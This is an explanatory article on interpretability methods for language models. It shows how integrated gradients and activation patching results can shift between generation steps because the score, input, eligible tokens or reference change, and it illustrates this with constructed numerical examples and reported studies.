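# Moving reference points in attribution and activation patching during text generation

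## How attribution and patching measure against a reference

Integrated gradients and activation patching are two methods for explaining why a neural network produced a particular output. Integrated gradients divides a number that the network computed, such as the probability of a word, among the parts of the input. In activation patching, an analyst replaces one intermediate result inside the network with the corresponding result from a run on another input, then measures how much the output changes. People who study large language models use integrated gradients to investigate, for example, whether a false sentence in a summary came from the source document. They use activation patching to find the components that retrieve a fact.

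Attribution and activation patching measure the importance of a word or model component by comparing the model's run with a reference, an input or set of activations in which that word or component is missing or different. Integrated gradients uses an artificial input called the baseline, and activation patching usually uses a second run of the model on an altered prompt. An image classifier gives one label for one image, so the analyst picks a reference once. A language model writing a paragraph makes a hundred or more predictions, each on a slightly longer input than the last, and the reference often has to change along with the input. Changing the reference can shift the attributions from one word to the next even when the model is still computing in the same way.

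### Next-token prediction

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. Each such prediction is one step. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is a product over the steps:

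$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

In the factor for step $t$, the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ that follow the prompt are the generated prefix, which the model has already written. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that every generated token is an output once and an input from then on. His example is a prompt that asks for a French translation of "The dog is black." When the model predicts "noir", its input is the English prompt plus "Le chien est", and those three French words help determine the fourth. The prompt stays the same, while the model supplies a growing share of the context. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) gives this difference as a reason not to treat the internal states of generated tokens as a simple extension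 of the prompt's.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence. The vector starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for that token, and every layer adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the two kinds of component that add to the vector. Attention heads mostly carry information from one position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. All these intermediate values are called the model's activations.

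In a causal transformer, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Training requires this because the model learns by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once, and if position 5 could attend to position 6, the model could just copy the answer. Later tokens therefore can't change what the model computed at earlier positions. Only the last position has access to the whole context, and the model's next-token prediction comes from the logits there, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains for one such model. With each new token, the prediction moves one position to the right.

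### Integrated gradients

Scoring an input's influence by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly, is the obvious method, but it can miss larger changes that the input caused. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and $x$ gets no credit for a change that it alone caused.

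Their remedy was to collect gradients all the way along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. For a score $F$ and the input's $i$-th number, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to its real value. The integral is the average gradient over that journey, and the factor in front is the distance that the $i$-th number travelled. The attributions add up to the change in score between the two ends:

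$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is completeness. The baseline appears on the right-hand side, so what the method divides up is a difference between two scores.

The function $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, which Sundararajan and colleagues use, shows how strongly attributions depend on the baseline. For the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the line between them runs through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where $x_1$ is always the smaller number. The gradient along this line is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ receives an attribution of $1 \times 1 = 1$ and $x_2$ receives $3 \times 0 = 0$. The attributions sum to 1, which equals $F(1,3) - F(0,0)$.

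If the baseline moves to $(1, 0)$ while the function and input stay the same, the path becomes $(1, 3\alpha)$. For the first third of the path, $x_2$ is the smaller number and has gradient 1; after that, the function is flat in $x_2$. So $x_2$ receives $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, and $x_1$, which is constant along the path, receives 0. Completeness still holds with the same total, but all the credit has moved from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

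A language model's inputs are token embeddings, each with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and analysts usually sum the attributions within each token to get one figure. They may also hold some tokens fixed, which in Nguyen's definition means that those tokens keep their real values in the forward pass but stay off the attribution path. This is the same as setting a token's baseline equal to its real embedding, which makes the factor $x_i - x'_i$ zero. If they hold the generated prefix fixed, the attributions add up to what the prompt contributes given that prefix, and the prefix gets zero attribution however much the prediction depends on it.

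Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the score difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advised checking completeness and adding points if the total is off. Adding points doesn't always fix the error, because completeness assumes a reasonably smooth function. Nguyen found a large residual on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such models, a routing step sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. The residual arose when he recomputed the routes at each point on the line, and keeping them fixed reduced it substantially.

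The original advice is to choose a baseline with a score near zero, because then $F(x) - F(x')$ is approximately $F(x)$ and one can read the attributions as shares of the output itself. The baseline should also convey "a complete absence of signal", because an input can score zero and still contain signal. For example, someone could minutely alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and using it as the baseline would fill the attributions with artifacts from the microscope. Similarly, both baselines in the two-variable example score exactly zero, but $(1, 0)$ already contains the value of $x_1$. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed using a black picture for images and an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no real word, for text.

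The near-zero rule does not transfer directly to language models. It was designed for functions with values between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. Analysts of language models more often explain a logit, whose zero point is arbitrary (adding 1 to every logit does not change the probabilities), or a log-probability, where zero means certainty. The completeness equation still holds, so the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, whatever the baseline score is.

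### Activation patching

Activation patching intervenes on components inside the model, whereas integrated gradients works from the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt with a known answer, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The corrupted run uses an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the analyst replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. If this restores "Paris", that component carried information needed for the answer. The analyst repeats the patched run for each component of interest.

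To put a number on this, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The patching effect is the change that the patch brings about in it, and dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives the recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

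Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch raised it by 3, which is half the gap of 6 between the corrupted and clean runs, so the recovery score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall outside that range because some components lower the logit difference. The formula uses the corrupted run twice, in the patching effect and in the quantity that scales it.

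One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one and measure how much of the gap the patch destroys. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions test different things. Patching clean into corrupted tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted into clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the head's output does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, so patching clean into corrupted finds the neuron but misses the head. Patching corrupted into clean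 finds the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings, because corrupting any of them breaks the completion.

The advantage reverses when components are redundant. If either of two heads is enough, damaging one leaves the output intact, while restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. Researchers have found backup heads in real models that contribute little until an analyst disables the main head, and then supply much of the missing effect, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. A component can therefore look unimportant only because another compensates when it is disabled.

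Patching in either direction detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate components that distinguish the two people, but not whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that works identically in both runs.

Patching is also slow, since each component needs its own run. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, count roughly a million connections between components in Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized model. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write it for a corrupted activation $e_{\text{corr}}$ that takes the place of a clean one, $e_{\text{clean}}$,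 with $L$ as the score:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Attribution patching uses a first-order Taylor estimate, which multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient. It takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get all the gradients. Like integrated gradients, it multiplies a distance from a reference by a slope, but it takes the slope only at the clean activation, while integrated gradients averages the slope along a line. It therefore has the same weakness as the plain gradient. If the score is flat at the clean activation, the estimate is close to zero whatever the real effect.

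Syed and colleagues compared the estimate with true patching on a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). Overall, the estimates were about twice as large as the effects measured by patching. Ranking connections by these estimates still recovered previously published circuits better than the slower automated search did on two of their three tasks. The method seems useful for deciding where to look but poor at measuring the size of an effect, which matters when comparing effect sizes between steps. A later variant, which Rai and colleagues use, replaces the single gradient with integrated gradients to make the estimate more reliable.

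### What counts as a change of mechanism

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the way activations, the units of representation within them, or the transformations applied to them are organised to produce a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports a similar usage in philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A mechanism is often described as a circuit, a subset of the model's components together with the connections between them. A mechanism switch occurs when the internal components or pathways that causally produce the output change from one step to another.

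A change from one step to the next counts as a switch only if the model uses a new pathway. If a model recites a list of names from its prompt, with the same attention heads doing the copying each time, a different name receives the attribution at every step because a different name is due, but there is no switch. If a model answers a question with "Paris" from knowledge stored in its MLPs, and two sentences later writes "Paris" again by copying it from its own text, that is a switch, because the pathway is new even though the output token is the same.

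Input attributions are poorly suited to telling such cases apart. Integrated gradients satisfies a condition that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance: two networks that give the same outputs for all inputs get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. They intended this as a virtue, and it is one for assigning credit to inputs, but it means that the method measures how the score responds to the input, not which components produce that response. They say that they had not addressed the logic the network employs. Attributions can also change when the mechanism does not, as in the $\min$ example, where they reverse completely while the function stays the same.

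Attributions to internal components come closer, but they too depend on the reference, and the backup heads show that a component's measured effect is not simply how much it contributes. Rai and colleagues treat differences in such attributions as hypotheses about mechanism, to be tested by other means. They test whether a circuit that explains one set of inputs also explains another. They wrote variants of four simple tasks, such as naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people or about three, and found a circuit for each variant. They then replaced the activations outside each circuit with those from a counterfactual prompt and measured how much of the model's performance on a sister variant remained. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs and in only one direction for 86. One-way transfer might mean that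 one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. Circuits transferred in neither direction for the other seven pairs, which Rai and colleagues count as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms.

They also tested whether attributions alone could reveal the differences, by clustering individual examples by their attribution patterns. In all seven of the clearest cases, the variants fell into separate clusters. For the other pairs, circuits built from the clusters did not show consistently clearer structure than circuits built from random groups. A large difference in attribution is therefore worth investigating, though a moderate one may mean very little. However, this evidence comes from comparing separate prompts, where the researchers could build a suitable counterfactual for each. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain one specific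 token, and that behaviour spread over several generated tokens remains hard to analyse.

Attributions are harder to interpret when an analyst follows a model through a sentence. In the French translation, suppose integrated gradients assigns most of the attribution to the prompt at "chien" and to the generated prefix at "noir". The model may have begun to rely on different heads, but the score is also for a different word, and the input is two words longer. If the baseline sets every embedding to zero, it is two words longer too, and its score for "noir" need not match its earlier score for "chien". The attributions alone don't show which of these changes caused the difference.

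## What changes in the calculation when a token is added

The differences between the step for "chien" and the step for "noir" belong to four parts of the calculation: the target score, the input, the eligible features (the tokens or components that are allowed to receive attribution) and the reference. Newly generated words join the eligible features unless the analyst holds them fixed. With a step number $t$ on each part, the completeness equation becomes

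$$\sum_{i \in E_t} \mathrm{IG}_i = F_t(x_t) - F_t(x'_t)$$

where $F_t$ is the target score, $x_t$ the input, $E_t$ the eligible features and $x'_t$ the baseline. The same four parts change in activation patching. The logit difference compares a new pair of words, both runs get longer, there are more positions to patch, and the corrupted run, which serves as the reference, now has a continuation of its own.

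Nguyen measured how much two of these matter within a single step, on 120 short factual questions that OLMoE-1B-7B answered in at most 16 tokens. He kept the text and the target token the same and changed only the score, from the token's logit to its log-probability. The two resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 means the same order. The logit depends on the target token alone, while the log-probability also falls when a competing token's logit rises, so its gradient also reflects the parts of the prompt that favour competitors. The target token and its competitors both change from one step to the next.

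Nguyen compared attributions with the generated prefix included among the eligible features and with it held fixed. When the prefix was eligible, it received 29% of the attribution on average, while the question received 25%. Holding the prefix fixed removed that 29% and also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens (a correlation of 0.63), with a little under half of the top five dropping out. Nguyen's scheme for specifying an attribution has no separate entry for the baseline, and he used zero embeddings everywhere except at positions he held fixed, so his results don't show how much the baseline contributes.

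### Earlier activations stay the same

In a causal transformer, later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the activations at those positions stay exactly the same as the input grows. This holds for dense models, which have no expert routing.

The attention formula shows why. For each position $i$, an attention head computes three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys to get weights, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

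$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights sum to 1, so an extra term in the denominator would lower all of them. The causal mask prevents this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the mask as a score of minus infinity for every later position. The exponential of that is zero, so both sums stop at $i$. The embedding at position $i$ is the same as before, and everything else in the layer works on one position at a time, so the first layer's output there doesn't change. Each later layer therefore receives the same input as before, and its output there doesn't change either.

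Software for running language models relies on this when it caches the keys and values of past tokens. At each step, it computes a query, key and value only for the new token (*BeaconKV*, 2026). *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes the attention weights as a table in which the new token adds a row at the bottom and a column that is zero in every earlier row.

The corrupted run is also an ordinary forward pass, just on different text, so its activations on "The Colosseum is in" do not change when later tokens are added. At any position in the prompt, the difference between the clean and corrupted activations is therefore the same vector at step 1 and at step 50. This difference is the factor $e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}$ in the attribution patching formula, so only the gradient can change at that position. As long as the reference at the old positions stays the same, any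 drift must come from the new positions and from the score, which is always computed for the latest prediction.

This gives the analyst a quick check. The model still computes the logits that predicted "chien" when it processes the finished sentence, and no later word can affect them. Attributing that prediction again from the full sentence should give the later words zero attribution and leave the other attributions unchanged. If they change by more than a rounding error, the baseline has moved or the code has a bug.

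In some mixture-of-experts models, adding a token can change the activations of earlier tokens. Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* that in expert-choice routing, each expert selects its tokens from the whole sequence at once. A new token can therefore displace an earlier one from an expert, which changes the earlier token's activations. In token-choice routing, each token selects its experts using only its own vector, so earlier activations don't change. OLMoE uses token-choice routing, but Nguyen found that its integrated gradients attributions still violate completeness. With 200 points on the path, their sum missed the score difference by a median of 47% when he recomputed the routes and 17% when he froze them. Errors this large could easily hide a real change between steps or be mistaken for one.

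On a computer, the equality is only approximate. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums, and the order can depend on how many tokens or requests the software processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines, reports that running one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model, always taking the most probable token, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With routines that fix the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. An analyst should therefore compare activations with a small tolerance, and save the generated tokens instead of generating them again, because a rounding difference can change the prefix itself. Compressing the cache to save memory, as *Lexico* (2024) does,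 adds another approximation.

### Four constructed examples

The following constructed examples use single numbers in place of embeddings. In each one, the analyst applies the same rule at every step. They show what can go wrong, but not how large the problem is in a real model.

Take a score that is the product of $n$ inputs, $F = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$, where $x_1$ is the prompt token and the others are generated tokens. Every input is 1 and the baseline is 0. A product represents words that only work in combination, since the score is zero if any of them is missing. Along the path from the baseline, every input equals $\alpha$, so the gradient for $x_1$ is the product of the other $n - 1$ inputs:

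$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha^{\,n-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{n}$$

The prompt token's attribution is 1 when it is alone, 1/2 with one generated token, and 1/4 with three. Yet the score is 1 at every length, and removing the prompt token would still reduce it to 0. If the analyst holds the later inputs fixed at 1, the gradient for $x_1$ is 1 along the whole path, and the prompt token's attribution stays at 1.

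The split of credit depends on the form of the interaction as well as the number of tokens. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1 x_2^3$, with both inputs at 1, the prompt token $x_1$ gets 1/4 and the single generated token $x_2$ gets 3/4. The result extends to functions smooth enough to expand around the baseline into a sum of such terms, because integrated gradients splits each term in this way. So wherever the prompt and the generated prefix interact, integrated gradients divides the credit for the interaction between them.

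Holding the prefix fixed doesn't always keep the prompt's attribution steady. Suppose that either a prompt token $x_1$ or a generated token $x_2$ is enough for the full score, as might happen when the model has already written out an answer that is also in the prompt. The score is then $F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. With both tokens on the path, each gets 1/2. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, the score is 1 whatever $x_1$ is, so the prompt token gets 0.

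The second example is a plain sum, $F = x_1 + \cdots + x_n$, again with every input at 1 and the baseline at 0. The gradient is 1 everywhere, so the prompt token's attribution is 1 at every length. The total attribution is $n$, so the prompt token's share of it falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 at lengths 1, 2 and 4, even though its contribution hasn't changed.

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) divided each prediction of a translation model between the source sentence and the generated prefix, in shares that sum to 1, and found that the source's share fell as the translation went on. The growing prefix could cause some of that fall by itself. The source's share also dropped sharply at the token that ends the sentence. Length is harder to use as an explanation there, because if every token had an equal share, adding one to a long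 sentence would barely change the split. The end-of-sentence token is also an unusual target. To compare source words with one another, the study divided each word's share by the source's total at that step, which removes the effect of the source's falling share.

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) set negative attributions to zero at each step and scale the rest to sum to 1. They then pass each generated token's credit back to the tokens that influenced it, until all of it reaches the prompt. This suits their aim of finding which parts of the prompt an answer depends on, directly or indirectly, but it makes the prompt's total credit 1 for every generated token, whatever the model does. If each generated token in the additive example divides its credit equally among the tokens before it, the only prompt token ends up with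 a credit of 1 at every step, although its direct share keeps falling.

In the third example the baseline moves. The score is the value of the prompt token, $p = 2$, and every later token has the value 0 and no effect on the score. As the baseline for every position, the analyst uses the mean of all the values in the current input. At length $n$ that mean is $2/n$, so the prompt token's attribution is

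$$2 - \frac{2}{n}$$

The score at the real input minus the score at the baseline is 0 at length 1, 1 at length 2 and 1.5 at length 4. The prompt token seems to gain importance as the model writes words unrelated to it. But the score at the real input stays at 2, while the score at the baseline falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5. This is reference drift, a change from one step to another in the reference or in the score measured at it.

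The causal mask keeps the model's activations on the real prompt the same when a token is added, but the running mean still changes the prompt's baseline. With the baseline fixed at 0, the attribution would be 2 at every length (in a real model, the score at a baseline of zeros can itself change with length). Applying the same rule at every step is therefore not enough to keep the reference matched. The baseline must also differ from the input in the same respect each time, and here the two are identical at length 1.

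The last example concerns patching. Suppose that restoring one attention head raises the logit difference by exactly 2 at two different steps:

| | Clean run | Corrupted run | Patched run | Effect | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier step | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 / 4 = 50% |
| Later step | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 / 2.5 = 80% |

The head has the same effect both times, but the corrupted run has moved closer to the clean one. This can happen in a forced continuation, where the analyst supplies the tokens generated in the clean run and those tokens contain clues to the clean answer. In a free continuation, where the model generates its own tokens, the gap between the runs could grow or shrink.

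Measuring the patch's effect in probabilities is also misleading, but in a different way. If the two answers are the only possible ones, the patch raises the probability of the clean answer from 27% to 73% at the earlier step and from 62% to 92% at the later one. The effect shrinks from 46 to 30 percentage points, while the recovery score grows and the effect in logits stays the same.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) avoids division by zero by replacing a gap of exactly 0 with 1. The formula then returns the raw effect in logits, which shouldn't be averaged with fractions. Small gaps are worse because they aren't replaced. With a gap of 0.01, an effect of 2 logits becomes a recovery score of 200, or 20,000%.

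Recovery scores can be compared within a single generation step without this problem. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, computes the same ratio for each layer and token position. All the patches on one prompt pair share a denominator, so the ratio ranks them in the same order as their raw effects if the clean run has the higher score. The denominator becomes a problem only when the analyst compares scores for different generated tokens.

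### Which quantities to compare between steps

| Quantity | Comparable between steps? |
|---|---|
| Activation at an earlier position, or its clean–corrupted difference | Yes, up to rounding, if the tokens up to that position are unchanged in each run |
| Raw attribution with the prefix eligible | Only if the new tokens don't interact with the prompt, and the score and baseline are comparable |
| Raw attribution with the prefix held fixed | Yes, as a measure of what the prompt adds to the existing prefix, if the score and baseline are comparable |
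| Share of the total attribution | No, because the total changes with the eligible tokens |
| Patching effect in logits | Yes, if the score compares the same two answers and the corruption is the same |
| Recovery score | Only if the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is the same |
| Patching effect in probability | Only if the corrupted run starts from the same probability |

In ordinary text, the condition on the score is the hardest to meet, because nearly every step predicts a different word. It is easier in an experiment that gives the model the same choice, such as "Paris" or "Rome", after continuations of different lengths. When the choices differ, one head might raise the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome" by 2, while another raises the logit of "noir" relative to "blanc" by 2. It isn't obvious that two heads with these equal effects matter equally.

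Reporting the numbers before any subtraction or division helps show which of them changed. For integrated gradients, these are the scores at the input and at the baseline; for patching, they are the logit differences in the clean, corrupted and patched runs. In the running-mean example, the pairs of scores are 2 and 2, then 2 and 1, then 2 and 0.5, so only the baseline score changed. In the product example, the scores are 1 and 0 at every length, so reporting them would not reveal the problem. The analyst has to run the attribution again with the later inputs held fixed to find out that the prompt token still accounts for the whole score.

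## Deciding what is being explained at each generated token

Whether to hold the generated prefix fixed depends on what the analyst wants to explain. "Which words made the model write 'noir' next?" and "Which English word does 'noir' translate?" are both sensible questions, but only the "next" question has generated words among its possible answers. Nguyen calls the full specification of such a question an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

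- **Score:** the number that the method divides up, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** whatever the analyst holds fixed. This is usually text, but it can also be an internal decision such as expert routing.
- **Output:** the token, sentence or answer that the analyst wants to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates text. The models discussed here write from left to right, but a diffusion language model refines a whole sequence over several rounds, so it has no next token to explain.
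- **Eligible features:** for example, the prompt alone or the prompt together with the generated prefix.

### Three questions about one translation

Nguyen sets out three questions for models that write from left to right. For the prompt $x$, which asks for a French translation of "The dog is black", they are:

| Question | Score | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log P(\text{noir} \mid x, \text{Le chien est})$ | Nothing | Prompt and generated prefix |
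| Prompt-conditioned | $\log P(\text{noir} \mid x, \text{Le chien est})$ | "Le chien est" | Prompt |
| Span-level | $\log P(\text{Le chien est noir} \mid x)$ | "Le chien est noir" | Prompt |

In his illustration, most of the attribution for the local question falls on "Le chien est", because those words narrow down what can come next, while most of the attribution for the prompt-conditioned question falls on "black". Neither result is wrong. The two questions are the same when the model predicts "Le", because there is no generated prefix yet, and they differ from "chien" onwards.

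The span-level score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the four French words, each given the words before it. Integrated gradients is linear in the score, so if the baseline is the same throughout, the span-level attributions are the sum of the four prompt-conditioned attributions. Words whose probability depends heavily on the prompt dominate that sum. Suppose that replacing the prompt with the baseline lowers the probability of "noir" from 90% to 1%, but that of "est" only from 95% to 80%. Then "noir" adds about 4.5 to the total and "est" adds 0.17. Because a span-level result combines the words, it can't show at which word the model's use of the prompt changed.

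### How much the choice changes the result

In Nguyen's experiment on questions from the public dataset Natural Questions, the generated prefix received 29% of the absolute attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt (the standing instructions before the question) 10%. The remaining 36% went to the template tokens that mark where each part of a chat begins and ends, much of it to the token that opens the whole text. Language models often direct a lot of attention to that opening token even though it carries no content.

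The shares therefore depend on whether the total includes the template tokens. Going by these averages, excluding them would raise the prefix's share from 29% to about 45%. The answers were also short, so these shares may not apply to longer texts.

Nguyen also tried the probability as the score, and measured what share of the top five prompt tokens each pair of rankings had in common. With the two correlations already given, the results are:

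| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Prefix eligible and prefix held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The lowest agreement is between log-probability and probability, which is surprising because one is just the logarithm of the other. At any single input their gradients point in the same direction:

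$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of the probability is $p$ times the gradient of the log-probability, so a plain gradient would rank the tokens identically for both scores. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because it averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the real input, and $p$ changes along that path. If the model becomes confident only near the real input, the probability version mostly reflects the gradients near that input, while the log-probability version weights the whole path equally.

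Some of the disagreement in the table may be numerical error, since completeness failed badly on this model, but the rankings are still informative. Nguyen tests a ranking by altering only the eligible features, leaving everything that was held fixed at its real value, and measuring the change in the same score. For the local question, he removed tokens in order of attribution and, in a separate test, restored them in that order. The attribution order did better than random orders for 91% of the target tokens in the removal test and 78% in the restoration test. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to how well a ranking did.

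### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen describes a practitioner who wants to know why a model's summary contains a fact that is not in the source document. The practitioner runs an attribution method on the invented word, with the source and the summary so far as input. Most of the attribution falls on the preceding words of the summary and little on the source. This does not by itself show that the source had nothing to do with the error, or that the model made up the fact from its own text.

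The self-attribution fallacy, as he calls it, is treating attribution to generated tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. The practitioner asked the local question, and the result correctly shows that the preceding words helped predict the next one. To find out which part of the source contributed, the practitioner has to hold the summary fixed up to the invented word and assign attribution only to the source. The two questions also lead to different repairs, because the first concerns how the model continues its own text and the second concerns a passage in the source.

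An analyst who tracks attribution across a whole answer can make the same mistake. The prefix's share of the attribution can grow as the prefix gets longer, and the analyst may wrongly report that the model gradually stops using the prompt.

### Prompt influence that passes through generated tokens

Holding the prefix fixed can hide where an error began. Suppose an ambiguous sentence in the source leads the model to write, wrongly, that a company is based in Paris, and a few words later the model adds "France". Because "Paris" in the fixed prefix may be enough to predict "France", the ambiguous sentence can receive almost no attribution for "France". Its influence would appear in the attribution for "Paris". When debugging an invented fact, it is therefore better to explain the first wrong token than the most conspicuous one.

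Walker and Ewetz try to recover this indirect influence with CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which passes each generated token's credit back to the prompt. CAGE scales the attributions at each step to sum to 1 and combines all the steps into a graph, in which every generated token has weighted links from the tokens before it. It then multiplies the weights along each route from a prompt token to the target and adds up the products.

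Take a prompt that says "Ana has 4 boxes of 5 pens. She loses 2 and shares the rest among 3 friends." The model writes "20", then "18", then "6". To keep the sum short, ignore all the other words and suppose that each generated number takes half its weight from each of the two numbers used to calculate it:

| Generated token | Direct weights |
|---|---|
| 20 | "4": 1/2, "5": 1/2 |
| 18 | "20": 1/2, "2": 1/2 |
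| 6 | "18": 1/2, "3": 1/2 |

If only direct links from the prompt count, "3" gets all the credit for the final answer. CAGE passes the half that belongs to "18" back to the sources of "18", with a quarter going to "2" and a quarter to "20". It then splits the quarter for "20" equally between "4" and "5". The final credits are 1/2 for "3", 1/4 for "2", and 1/8 each for "4" and "5".

With the direct weights in a matrix $A$, one row per token, the calculation for all tokens at once is

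$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $A$ holds the direct links, $A^2$ the routes through one intermediate token, $A^3$ the routes through two, and so on. The series ends because links only run forwards in the text. Walker and Ewetz also print a simpler formula for a single target token, which, taken literally, stops at $A + A^2$. In this example it would miss "4" and "5" altogether, and the credits would sum to only 3/4, so an implementation should use the full matrix.

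The example also shows why these credits are hard to compare between steps. The credit for "4" falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 as the model writes its three numbers, although the final answer depends on "4" as much as "20" did. It falls because every step divides a total of 1 among its inputs. Walker and Ewetz tested versions without this scaling, but the products along the routes could then grow very large. In one of their examples, they grew so large that a generated sentence outside the target appeared to be the only influence.

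Multiplying weights is also a loose model of how influence travels through text. A prompt word might raise the probability of "20" from 60% to 90%, and CAGE would credit the word for that increase and pass the credit on to later tokens. But if the model would have written "20" without that word, every later step would have received the same number. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct description of the model's internal computation, so a new route in the graph isn't evidence that the model switched mechanisms.

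CAGE was tested on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with five underlying attribution methods. For each method, it was compared with the usual procedure, which adds up direct attributions to the prompt and discards those to generated text. One test used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. A relevant sentence counted as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times the attribution that an equal split would give it. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average improvement across all 20 was 40%.

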